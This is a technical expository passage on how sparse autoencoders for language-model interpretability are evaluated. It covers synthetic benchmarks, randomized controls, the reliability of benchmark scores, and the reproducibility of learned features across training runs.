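For random dictionaries, codes can be recovered stably if n ≥ C k log(m/k). In this test, n is 100 and k log(m/k) is about 102, so the condition holds only if C is at most about 0.98. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a spark of 101, so a code with up to 50 active atoms is unique, but an SAE encoder has to find it in one pass.

Suppose an encoder already has the true atoms as its weights, and every active feature has strength 1. An active feature's inner product with the activity vector is then 1, plus or minus about 0.44 because of overlap with the other active features. An inactive feature's inner product is 0, plus or minus about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will have an inner product above 1 by chance, even though the gap is large for any one feature. Of the 20 atoms with the largest inner products, about 13 would belong to inactive features.

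The table shows the same calculation for SynthSAEBench, a larger artificial test, and for an SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma-2-2b. The Gemma calculation assumes that the model has exactly as many features as the SAE has latents.

| Setting | Dimensions (n) | Features (m) | Active (k) | k log(m/k) ÷ n | Wrong atoms among the k largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
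| Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 1.02 | about 65% |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 0.27 | about 11% |
| SAE for Gemma-2-2b | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 0.43 | about 29% |

By this measure, the test with 3,200 features is considerably harder than the Gemma SAE's task. The test copies the ratio of features to dimensions from real SAEs, but interference depends mainly on the ratio of *active* features to dimensions, which is 0.2 in the artificial data and 0.07 in the Gemma SAE. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many features Gemma has or how their directions are arranged. Still, a poor result on these data doesn't imply an equally poor result on a language model. But the difficulty doesn't fully explain why BatchTopK and JumpReLU did poorly, since TopK succeeded on the same data.

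### Adding hierarchy and correlation

Independent features are unrealistic and could make the test too easy. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of the 16,384 features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is, and features that share a parent are mutually exclusive, like "dog" and "bird" under "animal". They also added other correlations. They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features.

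One test measured how well each latent detected the true feature closest to it. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the same activity vectors, reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most frequent features. So the information was linearly present in the activity, but the SAEs failed to isolate some of it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer that current SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, not the hypothesis that features are directions. This is right for the artificial data, where the hypothesis is true by construction. For language models, the result shows only that one can't blame every failure on curved or nonlinear features if similar failures occur without any. Both SAE flaws and such features might still contribute to failures on language models.

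They also tested SAEs that replace the usual encoder with matching pursuit, the greedy search described earlier. These had the best reconstruction of all the SAEs but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance while their recovery got worse, probably because a flexible search can nearly always find some combination that fits when many atoms overlap in a small space. This supports Bricken and colleagues' preference for weak encoders and counts against the idea from O'Neill and colleagues' work that a better search would generally give a better dictionary.

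Two groups have already reached conflicting results on this benchmark. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, but worst when Korznikov and colleagues compared four types of SAE using their own training settings. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included in its plain form, did best in the second comparison. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The two groups measure recovery somewhat differently, but that seems unlikely to explain why Matryoshka went from best to worst. Training settings are a more plausible cause, so a result reported for BatchTopK or Matryoshka may apply only to one way of training it.

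### Board games, circuits and a microprocessor

Artificial data follow the sparse-sum model because they were generated from it. A more realistic test uses a trained network that researchers already know something about.

A transformer trained on transcripts of board games, for example, is given only the moves, but researchers can compute the state of every square at every point in the game, such as whether there is a knight on f3. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues fitted SAEs to transformers trained on chess and Othello and checked how well the latents identified such facts. The SAEs captured much of the board state, but less than linear probes trained with labels did.

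However, researchers can know the board without knowing which features the network uses to represent it. Early linear probes of the Othello network looked for black and white pieces and did poorly. Later researchers found that the network represents pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which linear probes can read easily. An SAE that correctly recovered these features would have failed a test that scored it on black and white.

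Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda tested SAEs on how a model completes sentences like the earlier one about Alice and Bob, a behavior whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out. They built a dictionary by hand from the known variables, such as which name appears in which position, and compared the SAEs with it. The SAEs found interpretable features for the task but gave less control over the model's answers than the hand-built dictionary did. The known mechanism covers only this type of sentence, so a latent that matches none of the variables might still correctly represent something else.

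The test system whose workings are most completely known is a microprocessor rather than a neural network. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the individual transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They recorded the transistors while the chip ran three video games and analyzed the recordings as if they had come from a brain.

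One method Jonas and Kording used was non-negative matrix factorization, a relative of sparse dictionary learning. It rebuilds the recordings as sums of a few patterns with non-negative coefficients, but it uses no explicit sparsity penalty and far fewer patterns than there are transistors. Some of the patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that distinguishes reading from writing memory. These are real and important variables of the chip, but Jonas and Kording could identify them only because they already knew the design, and the patterns did not reveal how the chip processes information. Recovering a system's real variables may therefore not explain how the system works. Jonas and Kording didn't fit an overcomplete sparse dictionary, so their study is little evidence about whether one would find more.

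### Networks with random weights

An untrained network has learned nothing, so an SAE fitted to it can't find learned features. The 2025 paper on randomly initialized transformers mentioned earlier has a later version titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. It compares trained Pythia language models of many sizes with versions whose weights were randomized in several ways. In many settings, the SAEs for random networks had reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks.

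Even a random transformer assigns each token its own fixed vector, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers. Apart from any information about position, the activity at the input is a sparse sum with exactly one active atom, the vector for the current token. An SAE can recover some of these vectors, and a latent active only on the word "left" is easy to describe. This probably also explains the single-token latents that Bricken and colleagues found after shuffling a network's weights.

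So the SAE for a random network may have found genuine structure that comes from the text. The scores are misleading only if someone takes them as evidence of what the network *learned*. The paper concludes that a high average interpretability score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has recovered learned features that matter to the computation. It recommends routinely comparing SAEs against randomized baselines and measuring how abstract their latents are. An abstract latent, active on many different words with a common meaning, would be harder to explain by the input alone.

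### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B in the usual way and compared them with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the atoms stay fixed at random directions while the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each atom may move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
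- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, while the thresholds and the atoms learn.

The comparison used several common scores. For interpretability, a language model guessed which of 100 texts would activate a latent, based on an automatically generated description of that latent. Random guessing would score 0.5. For sparse probing, the researchers picked the latent or latents that best separated examples of a concept, such as a language or a profession, from other examples, and trained a classifier on those latents. For editing, they copied latent values from a word like "Tokyo" to a word like "Paris" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language.

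In the headline comparison, the random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But these scores come from different random versions. In the full results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, none of the three random versions matched the trained SAE on every measure.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
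|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on single-latent probing but did much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing and nearly matched it on interpretability, but did clearly worse on probing with five latents.

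The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. In one run on Llama-3-8B, training of a random version of the SAE collapsed completely. This version explained none of the variance and probed at chance level, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. In that layer the editing test could hardly have distinguished a good dictionary from a bad one. In the layer shown in the table, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly above the 0.5 for doing nothing, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is well above it.

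None of the three versions is random throughout, either. The frozen decoder has a fully trained encoder, and it is the encoder that determines when a latent is active. Both interpretability and probing depend only on that, so a good score with random atoms doesn't mean the latents have learned nothing. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for these two scores, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. (That is still a surprisingly large share, given that each latent starts from a random direction and learns only a threshold.)

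The soft-frozen decoder leaves even more room for learning. An atom may combine 0.8 of its random starting direction with 0.6 of any direction at right angles to it, so it can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. The best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a true feature has almost no chance of lying within the region an atom is allowed to reach, but this only concerns exact matches, and an atom with a similarity of 0.6 could easily be good enough for editing.

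Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because ordinary training behaves similarly at first. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its atoms had hardly moved. They call this lazy training, in which small adjustments to random directions produce most of the reconstruction quality. This supports their main point that an SAE can achieve good reconstruction before it has found particular features. But the atoms might become accurate during the remaining 95% of training.

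With these qualifications, the random versions did better than most people would have expected, and the gaps on some scores are small. In a later version of the results, which marks statistical significance, trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B significantly outperformed the random versions in 6 of 10 comparisons for single-latent probing and 8 of 10 for editing. None of the significant differences involved the soft-frozen decoder. It is therefore too strong to say that the random versions as a group match trained SAEs, though it is fair to say that the soft-frozen decoder does on these two scores.

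### Associations that arise by chance

Random controls can also test individual latents. An SAE with 32,768 latents has so many that some will be associated with any given label by chance. Even if none were truly related to the label, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 1,600 of them.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, a technique from statistics. For each latent, one generates an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other latents but no additional information about the label. A classifier then receives all the latents and all the copies together. If wⱼ is the weight it gives to latent j and w̃ⱼ is the weight it gives to the copy, the score is

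Wⱼ = |wⱼ| − |w̃ⱼ|.

If a latent is unrelated to the label, its score against its copy is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The threshold is the lowest one that keeps the estimated share of false discoveries below a target, such as 10%.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The procedure selected 129 latents at the 10% target, which implies that at most 11 latents had negative scores at least as large in magnitude as the threshold.

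Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because the test only measures whether a latent adds information about *sentiment*. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script would presumably fail it on English film reviews, but that wouldn't make the latent noise. A latent might also fail because the sample was too small to detect its information about sentiment, or because other latents already provided that information. Conversely, a selected latent could easily be a mixture of several features, as long as the mixture was informative about sentiment.

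The guarantee also depends on the copies having the same distribution as the originals. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian model fitted to the latents' correlations, but SAE latents are often exactly zero and a Gaussian variable almost never is, so the 10% figure is only approximate. Copies that imitate the zeros would make the method useful for screening latents for a particular task, though it can't establish that a dictionary is correct.

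### Which scores track recovery?

Several of these controls depend on scores that might be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, including two not yet described here. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when certain latents are removed. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for recognizing one class and measures whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for related classes.

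To see whether the scores track recovery, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial equivalents of the probing, SCR and TPP tests. Recovery was the average cosine similarity between atoms and true features after matching them one to one. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and recovery, where 1 means the two rank the SAEs in the same order.

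| Score | Few latents used | Many latents used |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 (1 latent) | 0.49 (16) |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 (1 latent) | 0.87 (16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 latents) | 0.60 (500) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10 latents) | −0.64 (500) |

Sparse probing scores tracked feature recovery reasonably well. TPP scores were unrelated to recovery at the usual setting of 10 latents. When they did correlate with it, the correlation was at least as strong in a negative control that used features too rare to fit within the SAEs' capacity. SCR looked acceptable at 10 latents, but at 500, SAEs that recovered the features better tended to score worse.

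Chanin also built a perfect SAE whose atoms are the 4,096 most frequent true features and whose codes are exactly correct. At the usual setting, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, so it is hard to see how the score could be used to choose between dictionaries.

On a real model, Gemma-2-2b, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents removed both fell during SAE training, as if the SAEs had been getting worse from the start. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

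The other scores can't detect small differences between SAEs. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For the original form of single-latent probing, the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A newer form that uses 113 data sets instead of 5 reduces this threshold to 0.004. In the artificial test, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features when probed with 16 latents, although their recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

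Differences between training runs add more noise. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each and computed 34 scores. Only seven showed differences between the variants larger than chance variation, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant came first in each of the three runs. The scores ranked SAEs with very different designs in moderately similar orders (average rank correlation 0.44), but their rankings of the similar Matryoshka variants hardly matched (0.08).

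Two of the three main comparisons between trained and random SAEs use the interpretability and editing scores, but neither score has been tested against known features. Chanin couldn't test them this way because the artificial features have no meaning to describe in words and no language model uses them.

### Are the dictionaries at fault, or only the scores?

A defender of SAEs could reply that these results discredit the scores but not the dictionaries. If a good dictionary and a bad one get the same score, the score is a poor measure, and the dictionaries SAEs learn may still be good.

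The gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder on single-latent probing is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary for a reliable difference between single tests. The two could still differ greatly in how well they recover features, as SAEs with near-perfect probing scores did on the artificial data. Where Korznikov and colleagues used more demanding measures, such as explained variance or probing with five latents, the trained SAE outperformed every random version. They describe their work as a contribution to evaluation standards and "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". The same results also weaken their argument for setting aside TopK's success on artificial data, because that argument relies on random versions of TopK scoring about as well as trained ones on real activity.

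But this reply also weakens the case that SAEs recover a model's features, because interpretability and probing scores have been a large part of that case. An average interpretability score of 0.90 supports the claim only to the extent that a dictionary without the right features would be unlikely to reach it, and the soft-frozen decoder reached 0.87 or 0.88. Anyone who rejects the scores because they fail to separate trained SAEs from random ones can't also use them as evidence that the trained SAEs found the right features.

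The reply also doesn't apply to tests with known features, which compare atoms directly with the truth. In those tests, some SAEs missed almost all the features while reconstructing well, and even the best results on the more realistic data fell short of what the activity allowed. These failures have known causes in the objective, including absorption and hedging, so we should expect them in language models too. Artificial data can't settle how common they are in a language model, because that depends on how many features the model has, how often they occur together and how strongly they overlap.

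It seems that trained SAEs learn something that random versions lack, but that we can learn little from common scores about how much of it consists of true features. Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks, discussed later, avoid some of this difficulty because they don't require knowing the true features.

Researchers who propose a new type of SAE can include these controls in their evaluation. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three random versions on the same data with the same settings, repeating the comparison with several seeds, and reporting the gap on each score separately instead of a single pass or fail. For a test with known features, it makes sense to match the real recordings in the number of active features per dimension as well as in dictionary size. A new score also needs its own control. Researchers can compute the score for the perfect dictionary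 on artificial data and check that no trained SAE scores higher. SCR fails this test at its standard setting.

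## Repeating the fit and comparing the results

Without a list of true features, a researcher can still fit an SAE again from a different random seed (the number that sets its starting weights) and check whether the same atoms appear. If both fits recovered a feature's direction, their atoms for it must be close to each other. Suppose the two atoms have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, which is an angle of about 53 degrees. Then at least one of them is about 27 degrees or more from the true direction, whatever that is, so its cosine similarity to the feature is at most about 0.89.

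But two fits can agree and both be wrong, as happens with absorption. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, generated artificial data from 100 known features in 80 dimensions. Atoms from independent fits of an ordinary SAE had an average similarity of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the true features.

### Matching the atoms and comparing the codes

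To compare two fits, researchers first match their atoms, usually with the one-to-one matching that has the highest total cosine similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Suppose one fit returns the familiar atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.8, 0.6), and another returns e₁ = (0.6, 0.8), e₂ = (1, 0) and e₃ = (0, 1). Their cosine similarities are:

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
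| d₁ | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| d₂ | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| d₃ | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The best of the six possible matchings pairs d₁ with e₂, d₂ with e₃, and d₃ with e₁. Its average similarity is 0.99, so the dictionaries look almost identical.

The codes can still differ considerably. For the recording (1.6, 1.2), the exact non-negative code with the lowest L1 norm is 2d₃ in the first dictionary. In the second it is 1.5e₁ + 0.7e₂, because e₁ alone points in slightly the wrong direction. In terms of the matched atoms, the supports are {d₃} and {d₁, d₃}. They share one of two atoms, so their intersection over union is 0.5. The supports need their own comparison because a difference of 16 degrees in one atom was enough to activate another.

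Some researchers instead match each atom to the closest one in the other fit, without requiring the matches to be one-to-one. This takes less computation, but duplicate atoms can inflate the average similarity. If the second fit had two copies of d₁, one of d₃ and nothing for d₂, each of its atoms would have a perfect match in the first fit, so the average over its atoms would be 1, while one-to-one matching would give 0.8. In practice, the two rules usually agree. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that both rules gave nearly identical sets of matched atoms for GPT-2.

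### How many atoms come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched latents once by their encoder weights and once by their atoms. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two with about 33,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

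Most latents either had a close counterpart in the other SAE or had nothing similar there. Latents without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but some had convincing descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.87 at predicting which texts would activate it, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was only about 0.1. A single fit therefore probably misses many interpretable latents that another would find.

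Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. *Position* argues that researchers should make consistency a standard measure of SAE quality, and reports a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This score averages the similarity of all matched atoms, with no threshold, and ignores the encoder, so we can't compare it directly with Paulo and Belrose's percentages. If half the atoms matched at 0.98 and half at 0.62, the average would be 0.80, but at most half the latents would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's measure.

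However, the measure is probably not the only reason for the difference. In Song and colleagues' data, 83% of matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and judging by the overall average, most of these were well above it. Their SAEs had only 16,384 latents and were trained on the residual stream instead of an MLP. They also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that having more latents or more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. So high consistency is possible, but researchers can't assume it for a large SAE that wasn't tuned for it.

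Latents also vary widely around this average. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.96 between the most frequently active latents and their partners, but 0.51 for those active at most about twice per million tokens. Someone looking for a rare behavior would therefore rely on the least reproducible latents.

### Which penalty is steadier?

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs at the same level of sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse, partly because their L1 SAEs had many rarely active latents with poor matches.

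Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They call an atom stable if at least 95% of the other fits contain an atom similar to it, with a similarity of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% do.

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91 | 0.86 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
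| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose. L1 was more stable than TopK at about the same explained variance, although it used nearly three times as many active latents.

But the more stable method needn't be the more accurate one. Song and colleagues also tested recovery of 16 known features in 8 dimensions. TopK atoms had an average similarity of 0.97 with the true features, and those of a standard SAE had 0.63. With so few dimensions, random directions would score roughly 0.6, so the standard SAE may have recovered almost nothing. (For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, the corresponding figure is only about 0.15.)

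Low average agreement between fits doesn't always mean poor recovery. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 atoms for 80 features, similarity was 0.95 with the true features but 0.77 between fits. The comparison with the true features used only the best 80 atoms, while the comparison between fits included all 160, and the spare atoms differed from run to run. They suggest that agreement between fits can serve as a practical lower bound on recovery. This held in their experiments but not for Wang and colleagues' ordinary SAE, whose fits agreed with one another more than with the true features.

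### Stable atoms with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary can still have unstable codes by putting four atoms in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). With two active atoms, an encoder can reconstruct (1, 1) as the sum of the first pair or as about 0.75 times each atom in the second pair. Either pair can reconstruct any point in the plane, so two encoders could share the dictionary and never use the same atoms. Neither encoder is better if the only limit is the number of active atoms.

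The theorem shows that dictionaries with unstable codes exist. The paper's abstract overstates this result by presenting it as a theoretical demonstration that SAEs are highly unstable. In the proof's dictionary, all the atoms lie in a space with only k dimensions, where k is the number of active atoms allowed. For an SAE with 40 active latents and 768-dimensional activity, this would put every atom in the same 40-dimensional subspace. Only experiments can show how unstable the codes of trained SAEs are.

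The restricted isometry property would rule out this ambiguity. Nelson and colleagues' approximate version requires it only for the atoms that are active in either of two recordings. To measure how far a set of atoms is from being perpendicular, they add up each atom's squared cosine similarities with the others, then average these sums. The result is 0 for {d₁, d₂} and 0.64 for {d₁, d₃}. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.10. TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M scored 0.18, and penalizing this quantity in the training loss reduced it to 0.11.

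Their positive theorem says that two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign, if both meet four conditions:

- The reconstruction error is small on almost every input.
- The dictionary has the approximate restricted isometry property.
- The supports vary enough. For any atom, two recordings can have that atom and no other in common, and no two atoms always occur together.
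- For each support, the coefficients vary in every direction instead of staying on a line or a plane.

The differences between the two SAEs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

Nelson and colleagues corrected the last condition after the paper was accepted, when they checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, and found that the original condition was too weak. It required varied recordings for each support in one SAE, but the proof requires varied recordings that also share a support in the other SAE.

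The theorem guarantees little for current SAEs because their errors are large. On Pythia-160M, the error vector was about 40% as long as the activity vector. The conditions also apply to the SAE's codes, not to the network's features. In the earlier example where feature c occurs only with feature p, the absorbing dictionary meets the condition on supports, but the true dictionary doesn't. A dictionary could therefore meet all four conditions and be identifiable but wrong.

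### Making the SAE identifiable

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE, one after another. The first, AbsTopK, keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so an atom can have a negative coefficient. The second adds the penalty on atoms that aren't perpendicular. The third replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step encoder similar to ISTA, with a learned correction at each step. The artificial data had 4,096 known features in 768 dimensions, and all the SAEs had 4,096 latents. For Pythia-160M, 40 latents were active at a time.

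| SAE | Artificial data: atoms | Artificial data: supports | Pythia-160M: atoms | Pythia-160M: supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same with multistep encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The atom columns give the average similarity of matched atoms, and the support columns give intersection over union. An overlap of 0.40 means that two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M typically shared about 23 of the 40 latents each activated on a given input, even though their atoms were fairly similar.

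On the artificial data, allowing negative coefficients made the biggest difference to the atoms, but the test favored this change because the true coefficients were negative half the time. An SAE with non-negative codes would have needed 8,192 atoms to represent 4,096 features. The remaining problem was the encoder. When Nelson and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit to infer codes with the AbsTopK dictionaries, the overlap of supports rose from 0.49 to 0.91. The multistep encoder then almost solved the problem, as we might expect from work on the amortization gap. Its overlap was lower, at 0.87, when the true atoms came in clusters of similar directions.

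On Pythia-160M, the multistep encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four but the least stable atoms and supports. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to the optimization. Another possibility is that the artificial data had an exact sparse solution for every fit to converge on, while the model's activity has none, so a more flexible encoder has more ways to fit that activity. In SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit SAEs similarly had the best reconstruction but poor recovery.

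The penalty also reduced the overlap of supports on Pythia-160M, from 0.63 to 0.53, but increased it on DINOv2, a vision model, from 0.52 to 0.59. The most stable SAE for Pythia-160M was plain AbsTopK. Nelson and colleagues' theory seems to describe the artificial data well, but it doesn't yet predict what will make an SAE for a language model more stable.

### What happens to the atoms that don't come back

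When an atom fails to reappear, the new fit may have missed that part of the activity or divided it differently. To find out which, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. Most atoms reappeared in nearly every fit, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The unstable atoms contributed less to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Their latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still had a much smaller effect on both measures. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to refer to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

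Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many atoms are unstable because every fit finds the same subspace but represents it with different directions. They demonstrated this with artificial data in which 80 features had generic directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 lay in one plane. Atoms for the generic features reappeared almost every time, but atoms for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many pairs of directions can reconstruct any point in a plane, so different fits can find the same plane with different atoms.

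The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The atoms in an unstable set have an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they spread over, of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for stable atoms. But that is still about 460 dimensions, and a random subspace of this size would contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so substantial overlap between fits is not surprising. A classifier provides better evidence. It was trained to recognize unstable atoms in one SAE by their direction and worked almost as well on the atoms of another, with F1 scores of about 0.7. This suggests that instability is concentrated in particular regions of the activity space, though, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that every unstable atom has this cause.

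They also fitted SAEs to a GPT-2 with random weights, and a far smaller share of the atoms was stable. Stability therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one, which automatic interpretability scores often fail to do.

### Can a different procedure or more data help?

One approach is to give the latents a fixed order, so that latent 17 in one fit corresponds to latent 17 in another. Wang and colleagues' ordered SAE extends the Matryoshka idea by making every initial set of latents a group: the first latent, the first two, the first three, and so on. They prove that if the true sparse codes are unique and the features are ordered by frequency, the lowest-loss solution recovers every feature in that order.

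The theorem is hard to reconcile with hedging. Tilting the first atom slightly towards features that occur with it improves the one-atom reconstruction in proportion to the tilt, but harms the full reconstruction only in proportion to the tilt's square. A slightly tilted atom should therefore give the lowest total loss, so the theorem seems to need a further assumption.

In the test with 100 known features, the ordered SAE's average similarity with the true features was 0.81, compared with at most 0.50 for ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs. The features in this test had steadily decreasing frequencies, which suits the method. On Song and colleagues' artificial data, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as the others. On Gemma-2-2B, they were more stable than Matryoshka SAEs for roughly the first thousand latents but less stable on average over all 4,096.

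Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the atoms that reappeared most often across fits. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed the activity nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable atoms. Selecting atoms for stability is bound to make the dictionary more stable, so the more interesting result is that reconstruction suffered so little. The method requires training several SAEs, but not many.

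More data also helps. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, so it is a poor guide to whether the atoms have stabilized.

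However, these figures probably don't measure agreement between independent fits. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three examples of matched latents, both latents have the same number, such as 2782 in each SAE. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights, which makes agreement easier. Paulo and Belrose mention the same problem with Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from one seed. The main comparison also doesn't show how many latents two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens each would share, so we can't tell how close 29% is to the most we could expect.

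More data alone is unlikely to remove the disagreement between fits. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on a subset and on the full data converge to the same latents as the data grow, but their proof assumes that the objective has a single best dictionary and that training finds it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable atoms fell early in training and then leveled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

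### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Agreement between fits of the same size is weak evidence of what a larger dictionary would contain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested what larger SAEs add by inserting their latents into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improves, the latent has added information the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE probably already represented that information.

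In a comparison of GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close match in the smaller one. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was therefore missing features, not just representing them more coarsely.

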